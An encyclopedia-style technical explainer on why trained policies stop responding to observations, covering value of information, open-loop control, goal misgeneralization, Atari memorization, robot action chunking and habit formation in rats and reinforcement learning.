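# AI Policies That Stop Responding to Their Observations

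## What it means for a policy to ignore an observation

The policy of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts, such as a robot arm or a chatbot that can run searches, is the rule that maps what the system has observed so far to what it does next. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network that has been trained until its behaviour scores well. The behaviour can score well without depending on the information it should depend on. For example, a robot can make the same reaching motion whatever its camera picks up, because the object was always in the same place during training. A chatbot can give the same answer it would have given without searching, even when its search returns evidence against that answer.

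Researchers in several fields study this problem. Control engineers distinguish open-loop from closed-loop control, and psychologists study habits that outlast their usefulness. Machine-learning researchers write about shortcuts and about sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user more than the evidence supports. The causes differ, but the basic ideas are the same, and a toy problem with two doors can show how they fit together.

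### Policies, channels and training

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on its own actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) sets out the standard terms. An agent interacts with an environment and keeps an internal state, which is a running summary of what has happened. The policy picks an action from that state, the environment sends back an observation, and the agent updates its state before it acts again. A reward is a number that scores an action in a given situation, and the agent's goal is to maximize the expected sum of rewards, which is the average over possible outcomes. For a chatbot, the user's message and the result of a search are both observations, and the text it writes is an action.

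A channel is a source of observations that an experimenter could remove or change while leaving the other sources alone. A robot's camera is one channel and the typed instruction is another.

The training distribution is the set of situations a policy encounters during training, along with how often each occurs. In deployment, when the system's intended users are using it, the policy may encounter different situations, or the same ones in different proportions.

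Optimization pressure is how strongly training selects for the score. One can gauge it by counting updates or by measuring how far the policy has moved from the model that training started with. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the second method. It sets a budget for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained policy and the original one, a measure of how differently they distribute their responses. The budget matters because the score is often only a proxy, such as a second network's prediction of what people would prefer. The paper builds on a 2023 experiment by Gao and others, in which a fixed model stood in for the human judges. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the reward from that stand-in first rose, roughly as the square root of the divergence, and then fell.

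A closed-loop policy is one whose next action depends on what it has just observed. An open-loop policy follows a fixed course whatever it observes. Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations*, put this exactly. Write $H$ and $H'$ for any two histories of actions and observations that the policy might have behind it at step $t$. The policy is open-loop if

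$$\pi_t(H) = \pi_t(H') \quad \text{for every such pair and every } t.$$

Someone could write down an open-loop policy's whole sequence of actions before anything happens. Ignoring observations in this way sometimes doesn't hurt performance, as when the environment contains no chance events. The definition is all-or-nothing, so a robot that corrects its grip from camera images at every step is closed-loop even if it ignores its instructions entirely.

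### How much a sign tells

For example, a policy might be in a room that has two doors, with a reward of 1 behind one and nothing behind the other. A sign always shows which door is correct. The left door is correct 90% of the time, and the policy gets one choice.

Entropy measures how uncertain one should be before looking. For a variable $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, it is

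$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x),$$

in bits. Each outcome contributes its surprise, $\log_2(1/p)$, weighted by how often it occurs. A prize on the left is hardly surprising (0.152 bits) and a prize on the right is very surprising (3.32 bits), but the second is rare, and the average comes to 0.469 bits. For comparison, a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit.

Mutual information is how many bits of uncertainty about one variable disappear when one learns another:

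$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

where $H(X \mid Y)$ is the entropy of $X$ that remains, on average, after learning $Y$. The sign leaves no doubt about the door, so it carries the full 0.469 bits.

The same formula describes behaviour if the policy's action replaces the door. A policy that always goes left has zero mutual information with the sign, and one that follows the sign has 0.469 bits. Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, use this quantity to study human choice. They call the mutual information between states and actions "policy complexity" and treat it as mental effort. In their model, a person with little spare mental capacity relies on actions that are good in general, which in the two-door room means going left.

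Mutual information has an obvious weakness as a test of what a policy uses. Suppose a guard in the room also calls out the correct door and is never wrong. A policy that listens only to the guard will have 0.469 bits of mutual information with a sign it never looks at. Conditional mutual information is meant to deal with this. It is the mutual information that remains between two variables once a third is known:

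$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = H(X \mid Z) - H(X \mid Y, Z).$$

Let $X$ be the action, $Y$ the sign and $Z$ the guard's call. The result is zero for a policy that listens only to the guard, as it should be, but it is also zero for a policy that reads the sign and ignores the guard. This happens because the two sources always agree, so the sign cannot vary once the call is known. Records of past behaviour, however long, therefore cannot show which source a policy relies on. To find out, somebody has to make the sign and the guard disagree.

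*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines a policy as responding to a variable if setting the variable by hand to some value would change the decision in at least one possible circumstance. This holds even if the variable never takes that value on its own.

### What a sign is worth

Bits measure how much an observation tells. To find out what it is worth one has to bring in the reward, and the usual way of doing so goes back to Howard's information value theory of 1966. The value of an observation $O$ is the best expected reward with it minus the best without it:

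$$\mathrm{Value}(O) = \max_{\pi \text{ may use } O} \mathbb{E}[R] \;-\; \max_{\pi \text{ may not use } O} \mathbb{E}[R].$$

Without the sign, the best policy always goes left and earns 0.9 on average. Using the sign raises this to 1.0, so the sign is worth 0.1.

Both terms are maxima, so the value of an observation compares the best policy that has access to it with the best policy that doesn't. This value can't be negative, because a policy with access to the observation can ignore it. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) makes this point about decision problems in general. A trained network can do worse with an extra input than without it, but that is a fault in the network and doesn't change the observation's value.

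van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, call an observation "material" when its value is above zero. An observation can be informative without being material. Suppose the sign is right only 80% of the time. It still carries about 0.105 bits about the correct door. But when it points right, the left door remains the better bet, at about 69%, because left was so likely to begin with. The best policy goes left regardless and the sign is worth nothing, so a policy that disregards it is making no mistake.

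With the accurate sign, the reward gained per bit also varies. Liu and Gershman's framework can be used to find the maximum reward a policy could get if its dependence on the sign were limited to a given number of bits. Raising that maximum from 0.9 to 0.95 takes 0.183 bits, and raising it from 0.95 to 1.0 takes another 0.286.

### When training makes the sign worthless

Now change the frequencies. In training the left door is always correct. In deployment it is correct half the time.

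| | Left correct 90% of the time | Training: left always correct | Deployment: left correct half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for always going left | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Reward for following the sign | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Value of the sign | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Information in the sign (bits) | 0.469 | 0 | 1 |

In training, both policies take exactly the same actions and earn the maximum reward. The mutual information between sign and action is zero for both, because the sign never changes. More optimization of the same kind won't separate their scores, since neither can improve. But only one of them responds to the sign in the sense of Everitt and colleagues, and in deployment this makes a difference of half the available reward.

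Something very similar happened in CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player collects a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which a modest change to the training levels prevented this. Agents trained with coins scattered over the last 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. In the terms used above, the scattering gave the coin's position some value during training.

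A policy's score can mislead even when the observation has some value in training. Galozy (2026), in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, built a small grid world in which an agent can take a detour to find out which of two goals gives a reward. One goal gives it 90% of the time. A policy that skips the detour and heads for that goal earned a high return, but did badly when Galozy reversed the odds so that the goal gave the reward only 10% of the time. The policy that takes the detour earned a steady return in both cases.

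Galozy also proves a limit on what such a policy can promise. Let $d$ be the total difference between the policy's action probabilities after one cue and after the other, so that 0 means no response and 2 means a complete switch. If a wrong action costs at least $\Delta$ and the best attainable return is $V_{\max}$, a policy with $d \le \epsilon$ has a worst-case return, over all possible odds, of at most

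$$V_{\max} - \tfrac{\Delta}{2}(1 - \epsilon).$$

For the two doors, with $\epsilon = 0$, that gives 0.5. No policy that disregards the sign can guarantee more than a coin toss would, and always going left guarantees nothing at all, since the left door might never be correct. (The bound is looser than it has to be. Two probability distributions can differ on any one action by at most half of $d$, so $\epsilon/2$ would do in place of $\epsilon$.)

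Galozy also tested policies that already responded to a cue. Networks with memory first learned to use the cue when both cases were equally common, reaching a $d$ above 1.90. Training then continued with one case making up 98% of episodes. Reward under those odds stayed close to the best possible, but $d$ fell to about 1.37 on average and performance under reversed odds got worse. When the more common case made up 90% of episodes, $d$ fell only slightly, to 1.85. A skewed training distribution can therefore weaken a useful response while reward stays high, though in this setting the skew had to be severe.

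### Dependence on the wrong thing

A policy that depends more on its observations does not always do better. Suppose a coin toss unrelated to the doors decides whether the walls of the room are white or grey. A policy that goes left when the walls are white and right when they are grey depends entirely on what it observes. Its action shares one bit of mutual information with the wall colour, but it earns 0.5 on average, which is less than it would earn in the original room by always going left without looking.

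Measures of how much a policy's output varies do not show whether it is responding to the right part of the observation. *LoRN* (2026), a study of robot policies, collects a steering network's outputs over thousands of recorded observations, scales each to length one, and averages them. If $c$ is the length of the average, the "spread" is $1 - c^2$, which is zero when the network selects the same output every time. In the 90/10 room, with left counted as $+1$ and right as $-1$, the policy that follows the sign has a spread of 0.36 and the one that follows the wall colour has a spread of 1. The second policy is more responsive, but to the wrong thing. *LoRN* therefore uses separate measurements of how often the robot succeeds to judge whether the variation helps.

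Everitt and colleagues give a less artificial example, in which a university predicts applicants' future grades and gender is assumed to have no bearing on them. An optimal predictor then doesn't need to respond to gender, but a trained one could still do so.

Whether a policy's actions depend on an observation is a property of the policy, and we can test it by changing the observation and checking whether the actions change. The task determines whether they should depend on it, including what other channels are available and what counts as success. Whether the training score would differ between a policy that uses the observation and one that ignores it depends on the training distribution. People who conclude from a high score that the system must be using its camera are conflating these three questions.

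### The failure defined

The failure is not responding to an observation that has value in deployment for the people the system serves.

A policy does well to ignore wall colour, which doesn't help it choose a direction. It also does well to ignore the sign when a reliable guard is calling out the answer, because the value of an observation depends on what else the policy receives. Neither case counts as the failure described here. Responding is also a matter of degree. A policy that follows the sign half the time and otherwise goes left would earn 0.75 in deployment, losing half as much reward as a policy that always ignores the sign.

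The last words of the definition are needed because the training reward may not match what those people want. For example, if the reward is 1 for walking through any door, the sign has no value under that reward in training or deployment, and a policy that disregards it is optimal. But the sign is still worth 0.5 to a person who needs the correct door.

Channel ablation means removing, blanking or swapping one input channel and measuring how behaviour changes. An unchanged score does not prove that the policy ignored the channel. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) applied this method to a policy that controls how much a game-playing system plans. With the game observation set to zero, the average return fell from 44.0 to 34.4 in real-time Tetris but rose from 2,245.6 to 2,379.2 in Pac-Man.

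## Open-loop policies and when they are good enough

In some environments no policy can do better than a fixed list of actions. Suppose every episode starts in the same state $x_0$, and the next state follows from the current state and action by a fixed rule, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$. We can then run the best closed-loop policy once and record its actions. (If the policy sometimes acts at random, we record its best run.) Replaying those actions takes the system through the same states and earns the same reward. The original policy may have used its observations at every step, but the start state and the earlier actions already determined each one, so the observations had no value in the sense defined above.

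*A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach, 2024) introduces algorithms for learning open-loop policies. They look for one action per time step instead of one for every state the system might reach, which is a much smaller problem. The algorithms learned to swing up a pendulum without feedback. An open-loop controller also needs no sensors, and it can issue commands faster than sensors could report.

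The argument fails if a disturbance changes the state, because the remaining actions were chosen for a state the system is no longer in. How much this matters depends on whether the error shrinks or grows. Suppose the state is a single number and $x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t$. If a disturbance shifts the state by 1 and the actions stay the same, the state will be off by $a^{10}$ ten steps later. That is about 0.001 when $a = 0.5$, but about 58 when $a = 1.5$.

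Control engineers call the first kind of system stable. Eberhard and colleagues' fixed sequences coped with some randomness in stable systems. On two simulated walking tasks with varying starting positions, they did about as well as soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm that learns closed-loop policies. But an open-loop controller can't play Go, because it can't respond to the opponent's moves. It also can't keep an inverted pendulum balanced unless it uses vibration.

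### How much feedback can add

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), put a limit on what feedback can contribute. They treat control as a way to reduce uncertainty about a system's state. Let $X$ be the state before the controller acts, $X'$ the state afterwards, and $C$ the controller's choice of action. The reduction in entropy is $\Delta H = H(X) - H(X')$, and for a controller that uses feedback

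$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C),$$

where $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the largest reduction that open-loop control can achieve. Each bit the controller gathers about the state can therefore remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

For example, suppose a coin is lying in a closed box, heads or tails with equal probability, and the controller can either turn it over or leave it alone. The coin's state has an entropy of 1 bit. A controller without a sensor can't reduce this, since the coin will be heads half the time whatever the controller does. Now add a sensor that reports the correct face 90% of the time. Once the report is known, the remaining entropy is 0.469 bits, so the report carries $1 - 0.469 = 0.531$ bits of information about the coin. If the controller turns the coin over whenever the report is tails, the coin ends up heads 90% of the time, which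 leaves an entropy of 0.469 bits. The reduction is 0.531 bits, equal to the information the sensor provided. A perfect sensor would allow a reduction of 1 bit.

If the controller has a magnet that pulls the coin heads up from either position, it can remove the whole bit of uncertainty without a sensor. In general, for open-loop control to work despite an uncertain start, some action or the system's own dynamics must bring many different states together. The system with $a = 0.5$ does this by itself. With $a = 1.5$, each step multiplies the range of possible states by 1.5, which adds $\log_2 1.5 \approx 0.585$ bits of uncertainty. A controller must gather at least that much information per step to keep the uncertainty from growing.

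Touchette and Lloyd specify in a later paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, that $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ in the bound has to be the maximum over all possible starting distributions. This is because a sensor reading changes which states are likely, and an action might remove more uncertainty from the new distribution than from the old one. The bound also concerns entropy, not reward. A coin that always ends up tails has zero entropy, even if the goal was heads.

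### Memorizing Atari games

Reinforcement learning researchers ran into a practical version of this problem in the 2010s. The Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of dozens of Atari 2600 games, had become a standard test of learning algorithms. Its games were deterministic because the original console had no source of randomness and each game always began in the same state.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated the consequences of a game that never varies with an algorithm called the Brute. The Brute builds a tree of the histories of actions and screens it has gone through. Because the game never varies, it needs to try an action only once after a given history to learn what the action leads to. It follows the best sequence found so far, but occasionally takes a random action in case another sequence is better. In a 2015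 comparison that used a different scoring procedure, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

Machado and colleagues then proposed "sticky actions". At every step, with probability $\varsigma$, the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma,\\ a_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma.\end{cases}$$

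They set $\varsigma$ to 0.25. At that rate, a sequence with twenty changes of action has about a 0.3% chance of running exactly as planned. The table gives average scores after 50 million frames of training for the Brute and the Deep Q-Network (DQN), a neural network that learns to choose actions from the screen.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
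|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic version, the Brute scored well above DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, the Brute lost between 62% and 96% of its score in every game except Freeway, where it had barely scored before. DQN's score never changed by more than about 11%.

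Researchers had earlier tried milder remedies, such as starting each game after a random number of idle steps. Machado and colleagues point out that methods like the Brute still do well under this scheme because everything after the start remains deterministic. An agent can memorize one action sequence for each starting state and then only needs to identify which start it was given. Sticky actions, by contrast, add randomness throughout the game.

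Sticky actions later became the standard way to evaluate agents on these games, but researchers still used memorization as the first stage of a longer procedure. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) describes Go-Explore, an algorithm that saves promising game states, returns to them and explores from there, keeping the best action sequence for each. This produced sequences with superhuman scores in all 55 games tested. For eleven of the hardest games, the team then trained neural networks on these sequences with sticky actions switched on. In Montezuma's Revenge, the resulting policies scored 43,791 on average, compared with 24,758 for the memorized sequences, but in Gravitar the score fell from 13,385 to 7,588.

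### Policies that read the screen without needing it

The Brute was built to memorize. It is harder to tell what an ordinary trained network is doing, particularly a recurrent one, which carries a memory from step to step in the form of a long list of numbers. Such a network could be reacting to the screen, or it could in effect be counting steps. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found a way to turn these policies into machines small enough to inspect:

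1. Run the trained policy and record, at every step, its memory and its internal summary of the screen.
2. Train two small networks, one for the memories and one for the screen summaries, to compress each record into a short code and then reconstruct it. Every entry in a code has to be −1, 0 or 1.
3. Insert both networks into the policy, so that everything it remembers or sees has to pass through the codes. If the score drops, train the combined network to match the original's choices.
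4. Run this version and tabulate which memory code follows which, given the code for the screen. Each memory code goes with one action.

The table describes a finite-state machine, and a standard algorithm can then merge equivalent states. The researchers first tried their method on artificial tasks with known answers. In one of these the observations were useless, and the method correctly produced a machine with a single observation symbol, which means it treats all observations the same.

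Two Atari policies, for Bowling and Freeway, also turned out to be open-loop. The Bowling policy ran through an opening sequence and then repeated a loop. In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, the policy pressed "up" at every step. It scored 21, compared with 30.3 for the DQN result listed in the paper, so ignoring the traffic was not the best strategy even in a deterministic game. Converting a policy to a finite-state machine did not always preserve its behaviour. The Breakout policy scored 773 before conversion, and its finite-state versions scored at most 423.

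Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) argue in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that merging equivalent states hides how a policy works, because it lumps together moments of the game that have nothing in common. They kept the full finite-state machine and looked for its "decision points", the states where what happens next depends on the observation. A run of states with no decision points is a fixed sequence of actions.

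They then tested whether each decision mattered, using a procedure they call functional pruning. At each decision point, they removed the least-used branch, sent the machine down the most-used one instead, and ran it again to check the score. If the score fell by no more than a set tolerance, they left the branch out. Otherwise they put it back. Then they moved on to the next decision point. The table shows results for one of the two code sizes they tried.

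| Policy | Decision points before | Decision points after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 46 | 0 | 2,580 | 2,580 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 43 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,060 |
| Space Invaders | 102 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
| CartPole | 6 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | 9 | 2 | −77.1 | −80.7 |
| Lunar Lander | 195 | 184 | 180.4 | 172.2 |

All seven Atari policies ended up with no decision points and no loss of score. The same was true of policies from a stronger learning algorithm, including one that scored about 381,000 in Seaquest. The results were different in the three control tasks, which include randomness. In CartPole, where the policy has to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, two decisions remained, and they depended mainly on how fast the pole was falling and in which direction. In Lunar Lander, hardly any of the decisions could be removed.

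Danesh and colleagues call the Atari policies "pruned open-loop", which is different from never reading the screen. They compare such a policy to a driver who has two equally good routes to a shop and picks one according to whether the temperature is odd or even. The driver's choice depends on the thermometer, but always taking the same route would work just as well. One of their Pong policies was similar. It chose between three loops of actions at the start of each round, based on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, and any of the loops would have won the point. By the strict definition given earlier, the Freeway policy that always presses "up" is open-loop, but the driver and this Pong policy are not.

 

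These results don't prove that the networks ignored the screen. The finite-state machine contains only transitions that occurred during play, and in a deterministic game the screen always matches the policy's memory of how far it has got. One of the Pong machines in the study was a chain of 383 states with no decision points, which looks like pure memorization. But when the researchers merged its equivalent states, they got a machine that describes the same play with three states, all of which branch on the observation. Pruning shows that a policy could win these games without the screen, but it doesn't show what the network would do if the screen changed.

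Danesh and colleagues also tried their method on Atari games with added randomness, but it gave no clear answer. Most of the states in the machines appeared in only one episode. They suggest that the method may need improvement, or that the policies may have stored many separate action sequences and switched to whichever fitted best.

### Walking without sensors

Being able to do without an observation has practical advantages. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, made simulated robots walk, hop and swim by moving each joint back and forth along a sine wave:

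$$q_i(t) = a_i \sin(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i) + b_i.$$

Here $q_i$ is the target position of joint $i$, and $a_i$, $\varphi_i$ and $b_i$ set the size, timing and centre of its swing. The phase $\theta_i$ advances at a different speed in each half of the cycle. An optimizer tunes the parameters, a few dozen at most, and the whole motion can be computed in advance.

With the same training budget, SAC did much better on most of the simulated tasks. It scored 10,538 on HalfCheetah, compared with 2,400 for the oscillators, though the oscillators scored higher on Swimmer, 356 to 240. Raffin and colleagues then disrupted one of the sensors by adding noise or fixing its reading at zero or a large constant. SAC's performance fell quickly, and the other learned policies also got worse. The oscillators were unaffected because they don't use sensors, but random pushes did reduce their performance.

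A version of SAC trained with noise on that sensor learned to ignore it and still did well, so the sensor wasn't essential to the task. Ordinary SAC had come to depend on it anyway. A broken thermometer wouldn't harm the driver, because both routes are good, but a network that gets a reading outside its training range may do something it never did in training.

Raffin and colleagues also transferred both controllers from simulation to a real four-legged robot. SAC's speed fell from 0.81 metres per second in simulation to 0.04 on the robot, and the oscillators' speed fell from 0.55 to 0.36. This is weaker evidence against feedback than it looks, because SAC's commands were too jerky for the real motors and the researchers had deliberately left out the usual techniques for preparing a policy for the real world. The oscillators also had some feedback in simulation, where a lower-level controller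 used the joints' actual positions to turn the targets into forces.

### Robots that take several actions per look

Many current robots are designed to act for short periods without using new observations. Their policy takes in an observation, predicts a sequence of actions called a chunk, and executes some or all of it before using another observation. According to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), two robot-learning methods, *ACT* and *Diffusion Policy*, made this approach popular. It has since become standard in vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and a typed instruction into movements. One reason, described in *FutureRTC* (2026), is that these networks are too slow to produce a new action every time the motors need one.

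Chunks can help even when speed isn't a problem. Most of these robots learn by behavioural cloning, or copying recorded human demonstrations. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) compares policies on tasks where those that choose one action at a time fail almost completely and those that commit to 25 actions work.

One explanation is that errors compound. A cloned policy makes small errors, which take it into situations that the demonstrations don't cover, where it makes larger ones. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that chunks can prevent this exponential growth if the system is stable without feedback, like the example with $a = 0.5$. But compounding errors may not be the only reason. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, a closed-loop policy with random delays also performed well, although not as well as the chunks.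 Another explanation is that people follow plans that a single camera image doesn't reveal. Someone reaching around a cup may go left or right, and a policy that decides afresh at every step can waver between the two. *Bidirectional Decoding* (2024) shows mathematically that committing to a chunk imitates the demonstrator better when the environment is nearly deterministic, while looking at every step works better when it is highly random.

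A robot executing a chunk of actions can't respond to anything that happens before the chunk ends. In *REACT* (2026), a robot pouring rice with chunks of 50 actions kept pouring after the rice had passed the target mark. *DREAM-Chunk* (2026) models the risk as a fixed probability at each step that something makes the remaining actions wrong. If that probability is 1% and the steps are independent, this happens in about 10% of 10-action chunks and about 39% of 50-action chunks. Later actions in a chunk also seem to be less accurate even when nothing unexpected happens. *When to Switch* (2026) reports that robots in simulation did better when the policy predicted 40 actions and executed only the first 20 than when it predicted 20 and executed them all.

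Shorter chunks can make a policy perform worse. When the robots in *REACT* executed only 10 of every 50 predicted actions, their success rate fell and their average jerk, a measure of how abruptly they move, rose from 658.9 to 1,463.7 in simulation. Deciding more often gave the policy more chances to switch between incompatible ways of doing the task.

This seems to reflect a weakness of cloned policies more than an advantage of ignoring observations. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* notes that acting for long stretches without feedback is largely specific to imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, and in control methods that plan with a model of the robot, the best policies replan as fast as they can. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) concludes that in many settings a policy can perform well without the usual form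 of chunking.

Several groups have therefore tried to keep the smoothness of chunks while restoring some feedback. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) adjusts how much of each chunk the robot executes, using the network's attention weights, which indicate how strongly it draws on different parts of its input. The robot executes more actions per chunk while moving freely towards an object and fewer while grasping or placing one. Because a robot can process readings from its joints much faster than camera images, *πR²* (2026) feeds in new joint readings at every control step, even in the middle of a chunk, and updates the visual information whenever the slower part of the network has finished processing it. *FutureRTC* predicts what the robot will observe when a new chunk begins and plans from that prediction.

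## Habits in animals and in model-free learning

Psychologists define a habit as a response that a stimulus triggers and that is no longer sensitive to the value of its outcome. An animal with a habit still responds to its surroundings, such as the sight or sound that triggers the habit, but it does so whether or not the result is worth having. This differs from a robot partway through a chunk of actions, which doesn't respond to anything new until the chunk ends.

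Watching the behaviour isn't enough to identify a habit. When a hungry rat presses a lever that delivers food, it may do so because it expects and wants the food, or the lever may simply trigger the press. The two cases look the same as long as the rat still wants the food.

### Making the reward worthless

Around 1980 the psychologists Adams and Dickinson developed a way to tell them apart, the outcome-devaluation test. It has three steps:

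1. Train the animal to perform an action for a reward, such as pressing a lever for sucrose pellets.
2. Make the reward worthless without letting the animal perform the action. The experimenter can let the rat eat its fill, or give it pellets and then an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick.
3. Give the animal the chance to perform the action again, but deliver no reward. Compare it with animals whose reward has kept its value.

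If pellets arrived in step 3, the rat could learn from scratch that pressing now leads to something nasty. Without pellets, it can only press less by combining two things it already knows, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are now bad.

*Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) describes a 1982 experiment in which Adams tested the effect of long training. Every lever press earned a pellet, and some rats stopped training after 100 pellets while others went on to 500. Adams then gave half the rats in each group free pellets followed by lithium chloride, which made them ill. The other half received no pellets and a harmless injection. In a test without pellets, the sickened rats from the 100-pellet group pressed less than their controls, while those from the 500-pellet group pressed about as often as theirs. When Adams started delivering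 pellets again, the sickened rats in both groups pressed less than their controls, so the longer-trained rats had also learned to dislike the pellets but had not used this knowledge when deciding whether to press in the earlier test.

Repeating the lever press may have turned it into a habit, but the 500-pellet rats had also eaten more pellets. Adams separated the two in a further experiment. One group of rats earned 100 pellets, and another earned 500. A third earned 100 and received another 400 for free while the lever was out of reach. This third group also ignored the devaluation, so receiving many pellets in the chamber had apparently contributed to the habit.

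A habit can also be insensitive to what an action causes. In a 1998 experiment by Dickinson and others that Nelson describes, rats earned either 120 or 360 pellets on each of two levers. The experimenters then began to provide free sugar solution, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. The rats with less training pressed that lever less, while those with more training kept pressing it.

### Stored values and planning

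Reinforcement learning offers an explanation for these results. In model-free learning, the agent stores a value for each action in each situation and adjusts it after seeing what follows. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, give a common form of the update:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big).$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the stored value of action $a$ in situation $s$, $r$ is the reward that follows, and $s'$ is the next situation. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much one experience changes the value. The agent stores only how well the action has turned out, not what it leads to.

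Suppose that pressing the lever has a stored value of 1, that a pellet is now worth −1 and that $\alpha = 0.1$. If we treat the pellet as the end of the episode, the term for the next situation drops out, and each bad pellet moves the value a tenth of the way towards −1. After $n$ bad pellets it is

$$Q_n = -1 + 2 \times 0.9^n.$$

The value falls to 0.8, 0.62, 0.46, 0.31, 0.18, 0.06 and then −0.04, so the rat would have to press and get a bad pellet seven times before it valued pressing less than doing nothing. But it receives no pellets during the test. Each unrewarded press has $r = 0$, which moves the value towards zero but never below it. After seven unrewarded presses the value is 0.48, whether or not the rat has been sick. Both groups should therefore slow down at the same rate, which fits Adams's 500-pellet rats.

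The sickness directly lowers only the value of eating pellets. In the full update rule, that lower value can then reduce the value of pressing the lever through the term for the next situation, but only when a press is followed by a pellet.

In model-based learning, the agent predicts where each action leads and works out the action's value when it has to choose:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\big(R(s,a,s') + \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big),$$

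where $T$ is the predicted probability of reaching each next situation and $R$ is the predicted reward. If pressing always produces a pellet and pellets are worth −1, pressing is worth −1 the first time the rat considers it after being sick. No bad pellet has to follow a press.

Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain runs both kinds of learning and follows whichever gives the more certain estimate. Early in training, the stored values are based on only a few rewards, so planning is more reliable. With experience, the stored values become more certain and can control behavior instead.

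*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011) also accounts for the time planning takes. If planning takes time $\tau$ and the animal earns reward at an average rate $\bar R$, stopping to plan forgoes $\bar R\tau$ of reward. The benefit of planning is the expected gain from knowing an action's exact value, which counts only if it could change the choice. Training makes the stored values more certain, so the benefit eventually falls below the lost reward, and the animal shifts from planning to habit. Some direct evidence for this shift comes from rats, which at first pause at a maze junction and look from side to side before choosing, but do this much less after long training.

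The model also shows how a sensible rule can fail. The rule estimates the benefit of planning from the stored values alone. Sickness in step 2 doesn't change the stored value of pressing, so the estimated benefit stays low when planning would help most.

Real rats adjust faster than one might expect from the arithmetic once they start getting bad pellets. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, report that heavily trained rats then reduce their responding about as quickly as moderately trained ones. Damage to the brain areas that support goal-directed action weakens this adjustment. This may be because the planning system suppresses the habit when it gets direct evidence that something is wrong.

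### Habits as sequences of actions

Dezfouli and Balleine have proposed a different account, in which a habit is a series of actions that has become a single unit. For example, a person's planning system chooses "tie my shoes", and the individual steps follow without any further evaluation. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, give the example of a driver who means to stop at the dry cleaner's but drives straight to work.

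This account cast doubt on a popular source of evidence for model-free learning in people, the two-step task. A participant first chooses left or right. One choice usually leads to a green screen and the other to a yellow one, but 20% of the time each choice leads to the other screen. The participant then chooses left or right again and either wins money or doesn't.

Trials with a reversal help distinguish planning from model-free learning. Suppose someone chooses left, which usually leads to green, but lands on yellow and wins. A planner would choose right next time, because right usually leads to yellow, while a model-free learner would repeat left, because it was followed by a win. People show a mixture of the two patterns, and researchers had taken the tendency to repeat rewarded choices as a sign of model-free learning.

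But someone who chose "left, then left" as a unit would make the second move regardless of which screen came up. After a win, they only need to remember that this sequence led to money, so they repeat it. They behave like a model-free learner on these trials even though they are planning over sequences.

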